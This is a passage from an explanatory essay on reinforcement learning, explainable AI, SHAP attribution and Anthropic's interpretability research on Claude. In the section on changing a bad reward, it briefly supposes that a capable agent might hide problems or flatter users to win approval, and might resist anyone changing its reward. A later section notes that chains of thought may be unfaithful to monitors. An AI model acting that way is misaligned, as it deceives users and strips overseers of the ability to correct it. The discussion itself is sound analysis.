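where r is the reward just received and V is the reward that the learner predicts from a given situation. Suppose a light always comes shortly before a drop of juice worth 1, and γ is 1. At first the light means nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. After learning, the unexpected light produces the error (0 + 1 − 0 = 1), and the juice, now fully predicted, produces none (1 + 0 − 1 = 0). If the juice fails to arrive, the error is −1.

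In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys and found much the same pattern. The neurons fired at unexpected juice, later fired at the cue that predicted it, and briefly fired less than normal when the juice did not come. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described how this pattern matched temporal-difference learning. Later experiments that stimulated dopamine neurons in rats suggested that the dopamine signal can cause learning, not merely accompany it.

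This strongly supports the view that brains use something like reinforcement learning, but it does not show that they use nothing else. Animals can learn the layout of a place without any reward, and some dopamine neurons respond to movement or novelty. The prediction error also cannot explain where an animal's rewards come from, or how much of its ability was there at birth.

### Changing a bad reward

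According to Silver and colleagues, many different rewards would lead to similar abilities. This makes the pathway more plausible but also more dangerous, because an agent with a badly chosen reward would become just as capable as one with a good one. The pebble collector would learn to persuade people and run a company while caring only about pebbles. Vamplew and colleagues consider the risk unacceptable for an agent with a single reward, even if the method works.

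Silver and Sutton propose letting the reward change. A user might ask for help with fitness, and a neural network would turn this into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user became unhappy with the results, the network would adjust the mix of these measures. They suggest that in the thought experiment where an AI turns the whole planet into paperclips, signs of human concern could change the reward before that happened.

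The idea is sensible for mistakes that people notice early, but less reassuring for a very capable agent, which might win approval by hiding problems or flattering the user. An agent already getting high reward also has a reason to stop anyone from changing how it is rewarded. Silver and Sutton describe the method as a sketch and say it cannot guarantee perfect alignment. They also concede that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that no longer think in human terms may be harder to interpret.

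Silver and Sutton hope that the physical world will slow AI progress, since a drug trial takes time however clever the agent is. This would probably hold for medicine, but it would not hold for mathematics or software, where, as AlphaProof showed, an agent can gain a hundred million pieces of experience without waiting for physical events.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. He wants it to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as the largest seed investment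 ever made in Europe. Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) noted that the company had no established product at the time, so the valuation mostly reflects Silver's record and investors' hopes.

The company has since chosen Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September it confirmed that it had hired six senior people whom it calls cofounders. Four came from DeepMind, including Junhyuk Oh, whose earlier work on discovering learning algorithms could help with the shortage of efficient methods that the 2021 paper left unresolved.

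In 2025 Sutton presented a different approach, an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An *option* is a skill that lasts for many steps, such as walking to a door. The agent would invent small goals for itself, learn an option for reaching each one, learn to predict what the option does, and then plan with options instead of single movements. This might help the pebble collector, which could treat "hire a helper" as one step. Some parts of the design depend on learning methods that do not yet work reliably.

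He has also founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, to build agents that never stop learning. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, they argue that the world is so much more complicated than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge will always be approximate and need updating. They therefore call synthetic training data "a big mistake". They aim to build a system with a trillion weights that learns continuously on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

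The main technical obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method he helped develop. The method regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units, and in experiments it has kept networks able to learn new tasks. Keeping old abilities is a separate problem, and an agent that learns for years would need solutions to both.

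## DARPA's explainable AI programme and the SHAP method

Silver and Sutton expect an agent to acquire understanding because understanding helps it earn reward. DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the physicist David Deutsch think narrow AI lacks the ability to explain the world. DARPA has also funded research on a different problem, explaining AI systems' behaviour to people. The best-known tool for this is SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

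### Three waves of AI

John Launchbury, who ran DARPA's Information Innovation Office, divided AI into three waves in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In the first wave, experts write rules and a program works out what follows from them, as in tax software. These systems reason well within their rules but cannot learn. In the second wave, engineers train statistical models on large amounts of data. The models recognise faces and voices, but Launchbury thought they had little ability to reason or transfer knowledge between fields. He expected a third wave of systems that would build explanatory models of the world and use them to adapt to new situations.

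His best example is handwriting, which a statistical system needs 50,000 to 100,000 samples to read well. A system with a model of how the hand moves might need only one or two, because it can work out which movements made the marks on the page. This kind of efficient learning counts as intelligence under Chollet's definition.

In his other example, Launchbury would like a system that labels a picture "cat" to add that it saw ears, paws and fur. Those reasons explain the system's output without explaining anything about cats. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's page on its research programme, also conflates explaining a system's output with explaining the thing it describes, since it lists the programme among those expected to enable third-wave systems.

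Making a network's outputs explainable does not give the network an explanatory model of anything. A rule that forecasts a storm whenever air pressure falls by a certain amount is completely transparent, yet it contains nothing about why storms form. The reverse is also possible, since a physicist can find a correct theory without knowing how the idea came to her. Transparency and explanatory knowledge can also occur together, as when researchers taught grandmasters some of AlphaZero's chess ideas.

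In September 2018, DARPA announced more than $2 billion for the third wave, according to its *AI Next Campaign*. Defense One (2018) illustrated the limits of existing AI with an algorithm that could identify a dog's breed but not whether the dog needed food and water to survive. Current language models can answer that question, and many can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. These abilities came from training on more data, which Launchbury had thought would not be enough, though researchers disagree about whether language models contain explanatory models of the world.

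### Deutsch on explanation and reward

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that general intelligence is the ability to create explanations. For example, someone who imitates another person cutting a groove in wood and gathering dry kindling has to guess what each action is for, or the imitation will not produce a fire. Most guesses are wrong, so the learner also has to criticise and replace them. Updating probabilities is not enough, because it only lets the learner choose among existing guesses. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that all new knowledge, including science, comes from this cycle of guessing and criticism.

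Deutsch rejects the claim that reinforcement learning is sufficient for AGI because he concludes that training a program to meet a fixed objective cannot produce general intelligence. He says chess programs have improved since 1948 by confining their attention ever more tightly to moves that lead to a win. In his view, a general intelligence could also lose interest in winning, play for the most interesting position or invent another game. He regards goals as ideas like any others, which a thinker must be able to revise. He argues that a stream of rewards from outside would be "poison" to such a program.

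This is hard to accept in full, because evolution selected only for reproduction and still produced people who question their goals. Training on a fixed objective might likewise produce a system that can set its own objectives. Deutsch considers evolving AGI from simpler programs in a virtual world, but his main objection is that it would cause vast suffering, which is not a reason to think it would fail.

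He also treats the ability to explain as universal, so any person could in principle understand anything an AGI could, given enough time and memory. An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast asked him whether this applied to adults who cannot add up a bank deposit slip. If such adults could never explain quantum computing, the ability comes in degrees, and a machine might already have some of it.

Deutsch doubts that any fixed test could identify an AGI. But in September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him to imagine that a future GPT-8 had solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*. The test requires both a theory that explains the world and an account of the model's work that explains the model.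 That account would be good evidence only if it were faithful to how the model reached its answer.

### What DARPA's programme did

The programme itself had a more practical aim. If software recommends a video to an intelligence analyst, the analyst needs to know why before deciding whether to act on the recommendation. DARPA planned the programme in 2015, called for proposals in August 2016 and started work in May 2017. Eleven teams built explainable systems, another studied the psychology of explanation, and the US Naval Research Laboratory led the evaluation. The programme ended in 2021.

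The teams used three broad strategies. Some trained models that were interpretable from the start. Others modified neural networks to learn features people could name. The rest treated the network as a black box and fitted a simpler model to its behavior.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, a set of slides by Gunning, the programme's first manager, lists several ways to evaluate an explanation. Researchers could ask users whether it was clear, test whether users could predict what the system would do next, or check whether users' own decisions improved. They could also check whether users trusted the system when they should. An explanation can do well on one measure but not another, since a clear explanation might leave someone no better at the job.

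DARPA had planned to compare the teams on common problems, but decided it would learn more by letting them explore different ones. The results were more varied but harder to compare. The psychologists were also supposed to write a computational model of how explanation works. That proved too ambitious, and they produced descriptive models instead.

About 12,700 people took part in the user studies, roughly 10,800 of them without supervision on services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, who took over as manager in 2019, summarises what the teams learned. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. They were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual, but could make people perform worse if they took too much effort to interpret.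 Letting users give the system advice, such as a written rule for a self-driving car, raised their trust much more than explanations alone did.

These findings are sensible, but the slides give no effect sizes, and the preference for explanations is weak evidence that they help. One team compared four combinations of explanations for the same kind of AI and found that none was clearly best. But when the team gave people a structured procedure for reviewing the AI's decisions, they found more of the flaws in its reasoning, with fewer false alarms, than people without the procedure.

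Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare used selected example scans to teach radiologists how an algorithm diagnosed a collapsed lung. According to Turek, the radiologists were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. Understanding the algorithm helps them decide when to trust it, but does not by itself make them better at diagnosis.

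DARPA had assumed that more explainable models would usually be less accurate. Guided zoom, a technique from the University of California, Berkeley, showed that explanation methods can sometimes raise accuracy. It finds the part of an image behind a classification and checks whether that part resembles the evidence the network used in training. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird species, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dog breeds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains are small, and explaining a network does not generally improve its accuracy.

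### How SHAP divides the credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP the same year the DARPA teams started work. It explains one prediction at a time by giving each input, or *feature*, a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. The numbers are *Shapley values*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out what a group of players earns together:

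φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's output given only those features. The second bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to the set. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. SHAP therefore adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each one makes.

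Suppose a model's output is 10 with neither of two features, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 60 with both:

| Order | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

SHAP assigns 30 to A and 20 to B, which together with the starting value of 10 add up to the output of 60. Alone, A would add only 20 and B only 10. The remaining 20 comes from having both features, and SHAP splits it equally between them. The SHAP values do not show this interaction, because a model in which A always added 30 and B always added 20 would have the same values.

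Lundberg and Lee justify the method with three properties. *Local accuracy* means that the credits and the starting value add up to the model's output. *Missingness* means that an absent feature gets no credit. *Consistency* means that a feature's credit does not fall if the model changes in a way that leaves the feature's contribution the same or larger, whichever other features are present. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive credits with all three properties. LIME, an earlier method that fits a simple linear model to the black box around one input, can violate local accuracy or consistency.

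An exact calculation has to consider every set of features. Two features have 4 sets, but 30 have more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead estimates the values by fitting a weighted linear model to the outputs for a sample of sets. If the model being explained is itself linear and its features are independent, each feature's credit is just its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average.

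### What "with neither" assumes

Most models cannot run with features missing, so somebody has to define the output "with neither". It is usually the model's average output or its output for a chosen baseline, such as an empty string for a model that reads text, as *The Explanation Game* (2019) explains. If the 10 in the example is an average over past loan applicants, A's credit of 30 only compares this applicant with them. A different group of past applicants would give a different starting value and possibly different credits.

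The credit SHAP gives each feature also depends on how missing features are filled in. Suppose a medical model uses a patient's height in centimetres and ignores a second column that gives the same height in inches. Its average output is 10, and its output for this patient is 20. If missing values are copied at random from other patients, knowing only the inches leaves the average output at 10, so the centimetres get all 10 points of credit. If missing values must fit what is already known, knowing either column is enough to work out the height and bring the output to 20, so each gets 5 points.

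The random method describes what the model does, but it requires running the model on impossible patients who are both 190 centimetres and 60 inches tall. The other method avoids this by describing what can be learned from the data, but it credits a column that the model never uses. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the second method but often approximate it by assuming that features are independent, which turns it into the first. Both methods satisfy all three properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that, in general, the proof of uniqueness applies only after someone has chosen how to calculate v, and that this choice matters.

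### Evidence against attribution methods

Some popular explanation methods barely depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classification. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. If an explanation reflected what the network had learned, it should have changed as the trained weights were removed. Simple gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, did change, but guided backpropagation kept producing similar maps even when the later layers were random. It acted somewhat like an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without any training.

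The test did not include SHAP, and passing it would show only that a method depends on the weights, not that its explanations are right. Later critics argued that the test can also reject good explanations. Strong signals from the earlier layers still influence the output after the later layers are randomised, so even a good explanation might keep some of its original appearance.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues raise a more basic problem that does apply to SHAP. They consider methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, it gives each feature the credit it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both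 properties. They prove that for sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, credits from such methods can be no better than random guessing at showing what would happen if a feature changed.

A model with one feature shows why. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants only on the size of the loan they request. The average score is 50 and one applicant scores 60, so completeness requires a credit of +10 for loan size. Two models can both produce these scores even if, near this applicant's request, the score rises with loan size in one and falls in the other, because they can differ at other loan sizes. The credit is +10 in both cases, so the applicant can't use it to decide whether to ask for more or less. By linearity, the same problem applies to each feature of a model that adds up a separate effect for each one.

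A credit of zero can be just as misleading, because the applicant's request may happen to produce the average score even if a small change to it would move the score a lot. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the results. That conclusion might be true, but the Shapley values alone could not establish it.

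The theorem concerns the worst case, and networks trained on real data may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues tried to address this by showing that the methods can also fail on average, in theory for simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend asking a precise question and testing the model directly. For example, the applicant could enter a slightly larger and a slightly smaller request and compare the scores. SHAP remains a reasonable way to share out the difference between a prediction and the average, which is what it was built to do, but people often want to know something else.

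### When explanations make people trust wrong answers

Explanations can also persuade people to accept an AI's mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

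In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the 2.2-point improvement could have been due to chance. Some of the highlights showed that the model relied on irrelevant parts of the image, but this did not protect the clinicians from its errors.

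These results partly conflict with DARPA's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. The type of explanation may account for the difference. An explanation that argues for one answer can make a mistake more convincing, while a user with time to compare many decisions may notice a pattern of errors. In either case, users' trust in an explanation does not show that it has helped them.

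### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues against trying to explain black boxes when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation which matched the black box in every case would be an equally good model, making the original unnecessary. A simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a defendant or patient cannot tell whether their own case is in the other 10%. Highlighting the pixels that a network relies on also doesn't show how it uses them. In Rudin's example, the highlights offered as an explanation for labelling a picture a husky look much the same as those for labelling it a flute.

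Rudin recommends models that people can follow from the start. One example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. This model is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that US courts have used. Rudin thinks such models are common, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. DARPA's chart shows accuracy falling as explainability rises, which she calls fictional. Gunning's slides do label the chart "notional", meaning that it doesn't show measured data.

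Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. A single pixel means very little, and nobody has found a short list of rules that recognises faces or writes software as well as a large network. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that justify a label by comparing parts of the picture with training examples, and these come close to ordinary networks on some tasks. Nothing similar yet exists for frontier language models. If general intelligence requires networks on that scale, Rudin would advise keeping them out of decisions about bail or treatment. This position is consistent, but it does not offer a route to AGI.

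Interpretable models do not always help their users either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate New York apartment prices with help from a model. Participants could more easily predict the output of a transparent model with only two features. But those who could see a model's workings were worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. Rudin could reply that an expert or a regulator will study a model more carefully than a participant in an online experiment, and that a transparent model at least makes this possible.

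### Attribution in large language models

SHAP can treat the words, sentences or documents in a language model's prompt as features. The interactions that SHAP averages away then matter much more. Suppose a model scores the sentiment of "not bad" as +1, "bad" alone as −3, "not" alone as −1 and an empty prompt as 0. The word "not" gets a credit of (−1 + 4) / 2, or +1.5, and "bad" gets (−3 + 2) / 2, or −0.5. These credits correctly add up to +1, but they make "not" look like a positive word, when its effect comes from reversing the word after it.

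*SPEX* (2025), by Kang, Butler and colleagues, presents a method for finding such combinations directly. Earlier methods for finding interactions could handle only about 20 features, while SPEX can handle about 1,000 by assuming that only a few combinations matter much. When parts of a long prompt were removed, SPEX predicted the change in the model's output up to 20% better than methods that credit each feature separately. On questions that required linking facts from different passages, it identified combinations that matched those human annotators had marked. However, deleting words can still leave fragments unlike the text the model normally processes.

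Shapley values can also show which kinds of input a model relies on. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) applies them to models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos and finds that they depend heavily on the text. A developer could use that result to design questions that require watching the video.

For a reasoning model, however, knowing which parts of the prompt mattered explains little of how it reached its answer. Two models could rely on the same sentence while one reasons from it and the other recalls a memorised solution. To tell them apart, researchers must test them on new problems or examine their internal computation.

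## Tracing the internal computation of Claude

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers used a method called *circuit tracing* to follow some of the internal steps between prompt and answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models.

### Why single neurons mix meanings

Researchers can't read a language model's computation directly from its neurons, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than to a single concept such as Texas or capital cities. The likely reason is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts.

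Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to represent three concepts. It could use the patterns A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three evenly spaced directions. The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so it doesn't correspond to any single one. A later unit can detect A by taking the first neuron's value and replacing negative values with zero, which gives 1 for A and 0 for B or C. Similar units can detect B and C by combining both neurons. If A and B occur together, their patterns partly cancel and each detector gives only about 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are active at once, which is usually true of a piece of text.

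### Features and attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, separate the concepts by training a second network to imitate part of the first. The second network, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, stands in for the layers between the attention layers, which process each token separately. Its units are called *features*. They read the model's internal state x and try to reconstruct the layer's output y:

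a = JumpReLU(W_enc · x) and ŷ = Σ W_dec · a

Here a is the list of feature activations, the W's are weights, and the sum runs over the features of this layer and all earlier ones. JumpReLU keeps any number above a threshold and turns the rest into zero. Training minimises

‖ŷ − y‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the number and strength of the active features, which pushes the transcoder to describe each token with only a few features. Many features match concepts that people recognise. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

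An *attribution graph* maps how the active features influence each other and the answer on one prompt. The strength of a link is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the second. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.4, the link has a strength of 0.8. The strengths of all the links into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if this total passes its threshold.

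This simple addition is possible because the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's reconstruction is wrong, so the replacement gives exactly the same answer as the original on that prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about nine-tenths of the graph's nodes, which reduces the share of behavior it explains by about a fifth.

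### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin", and there were also direct links from Dallas to Austin.

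Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested the graph's predictions on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Claude gave answers that were not capitals.

They then changed the middle step. They first ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". The model must have been using the state to find the capital, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not explain that answer. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though the new features had to be activated more strongly.

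Lindsey and colleagues also used the method to find evidence of planning. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the next line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line that led naturally to "habit" instead. A model that produces one word at a time can therefore choose the end of a line first and write towards it. The researchers found these planning features in only about half the poems they studied, either because Claude does not always plan or because the transcoder missed them.

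### How far circuit tracing reaches

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as a biased sample of successes. When the method works, a trained researcher can spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. At that rate, one person working full-time would need six months to a year to examine 1,000 answers, even if every graph were informative.

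The replacement model is also only a rough copy of the original. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement built with the largest transcoder, without error terms, predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original predicted easily, so the replacement would match it more often on ordinary text. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error was about 22%.

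The graphs miss some essential parts of the computation. Because the researchers hold attention fixed, a graph cannot show why the model attended to one word rather than another. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, Claude correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature that responds to text following "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. In another case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and Claude refused. The graph represented the scrambled words almost entirely as error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

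Features can also be narrower than the concepts people want to study. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They deal with this by grouping similar features by hand, which takes time and requires subjective judgment.

The intervention tests are the best protection against plausible but false explanations, but they are fairly coarse. Researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, and they often try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. In a broader check, the graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. The predictions were good for the next few layers but much worse for later ones. The Dallas result is convincing because the swap produced a specific and correct new answer, which researchers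 would be unlikely to predict from a badly mistaken explanation.

### A workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Circuit tracing explains Claude's computation on one prompt at a time. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) looked for a more general feature of Claude's computation, one that works like the shared workspace in *global workspace theory*. This theory holds that most of the brain's processing happens in specialised systems outside awareness, and that people become conscious of information when it enters a workspace that all those systems can use. The researchers mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

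Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, finds the words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, it calculates

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the model's state at that layer and h_final is its state at the last layer, from which it chooses the next token. The derivative measures how a small change in the first would alter the second. The average covers the current and later positions in 1,000 prompts. Applying J_ℓ to a state gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens describe the state in words. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one prompt, so the lens picks out what the model is generally in a position to mention, even if it never does so.

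Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude's middle layers produced "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word corresponds to a direction in the model's internal state. When researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also checked that the "spider" direction was not simply carrying information about the number 8. Swapping the intermediate word took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the model had used the animal before it computed the number of legs.

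Gurnee and colleagues use the name *J-space* for the part of the internal state that a small number of these word directions can describe. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. To test whether this small part matters more than the rest, they built representations of concepts without using the lens, divided each into a part inside J-space and a part outside it, and swapped each part separately:

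| What the researchers swapped | Asked to name something it was thinking of, the model ranked the new item in its top five | Asked a two-step question, the model answered for the new middle step |
|---|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside J-space | 5% | 28% |

The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers kept the swap from changing J-space indirectly. So most of a concept's representation lies outside J-space, but Claude relies mainly on the part inside when it reports the concept or reasons with it.

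Some processing does not need J-space. While Claude was reading a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in J-space. When asked, Claude said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into it.

Anthropic also removed the ten strongest word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Scores on multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification barely changed. Two-step reasoning scores fell almost to zero under the heaviest version, and translation, summarising and sonnet writing dropped well below the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic wrote in a summary for general readers that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". This is too strong, since Claude did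 much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its steps.

Another reason for caution comes from a test of whether different parts of the model could use the same representation. The researchers swapped one item for another across 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital, language or continent. Only 76 of 192 swaps ranked the right new answer first, and doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Swaps worked well for countries but badly for small numbers. The lens also covers only concepts that match a single token, and it gives mostly noise in the first third of the network.

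Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, were among the outside researchers Anthropic invited to respond. They call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research" in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They had wanted evidence of *ignition*, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into human awareness. Gurnee and colleagues added a test that blended two countries into one ambiguous input. Early layers represented the blend, but from about a third of the way through the network, the model settled sharply on one country. Dehaene and Naccache find this suggestive, but note that the model lacks a body, lasting memories and the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain.

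Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, are less sure that J-space is a single workspace. In the original theory, separate modules all receive the workspace's contents, and nobody has found such modules in Claude. They also note that the lens may miss concepts that no single word expresses, which makes the workspace's capacity hard to measure. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, so those results are not unique to Claude. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, also reproduces a small example on an open model.

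If the comparison with the brain holds up, it complicates the argument that engineers must copy the brain to reach general intelligence. Claude developed a workspace during ordinary training without anyone designing it, presumably because it was useful. This happened on ordinary processors and without spiking neurons. The brain's organisation may still be a good guide to what a general system needs, but developers might not have to build it in.

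### The dispute over reverse engineering

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case for this research in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that it is unacceptable for people to know so little about how very powerful systems work, and hoped for something like an MRI scan of a model that could reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, but worried that powerful AI might arrive before the tools were ready.

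A month earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had published discouraging results for *sparse autoencoders*, which are closely related to transcoders and reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features. The team used them to detect harmful requests and compared them with *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of a layer's activity, with weights learned from labelled examples. The probes did better, including on kinds of requests absent from their training data, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

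Lindsey and colleagues argue that a probe can only look for something researchers have already thought of, and they expect guessing correctly to become harder as models grow more complex. Someone who had never suspected that Claude plans its rhymes would not have trained a probe to find the plan. This is a good defence of sparse features as a tool for discovery, but it does not help a company that needs a reliable detector for a known danger. Researchers may also be able to make discoveries without sparse features by using the Jacobian lens, which describes the model's state in words from the model's vocabulary.

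In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers cannot expect to compress an enormous network into an explanation that a person can follow. They think AI researchers should start from large-scale patterns of activity and behavior, just as scientists predict the weather without tracking every molecule. They also complain that years of work on individual mechanisms have produced little of practical value.

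The circuit-tracing results support part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument. Lindsey and colleagues report "massive complexity" behind even simple answers, and say that a faithful account would apparently need an overwhelmingly large graph. A defender can reply that a partial account is often enough, just as doctors treat infections without understanding every process in a cell. The workspace finding is a stronger reply, because J-space holds a small part of the model's activity but controls much of its reasoning. But Hendrycks and Hiscott could reasonably say this result supports their view, since the lens measures broad effects on the model's output and does not trace individual circuits.

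*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Nanda and colleagues in December 2025, takes a middle position. It drops complete reverse engineering as the goal and proposes choosing a concrete safety problem, measuring progress on a proxy task, and trying simple methods before complicated ones. A method chosen because it passes today's tests might fail on a more capable model that hides its aims better. Nanda and colleagues could reply that a partly understood mechanism offers no guarantee either. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

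### Reading the chain of thought

Reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, takes much less work than tracing its internal computation. It requires no access to the weights, and a second model can check thousands of chains of thought automatically. But a chain of thought may not be faithful, because training usually rewards the answer and not an accurate account of how the model reached it.

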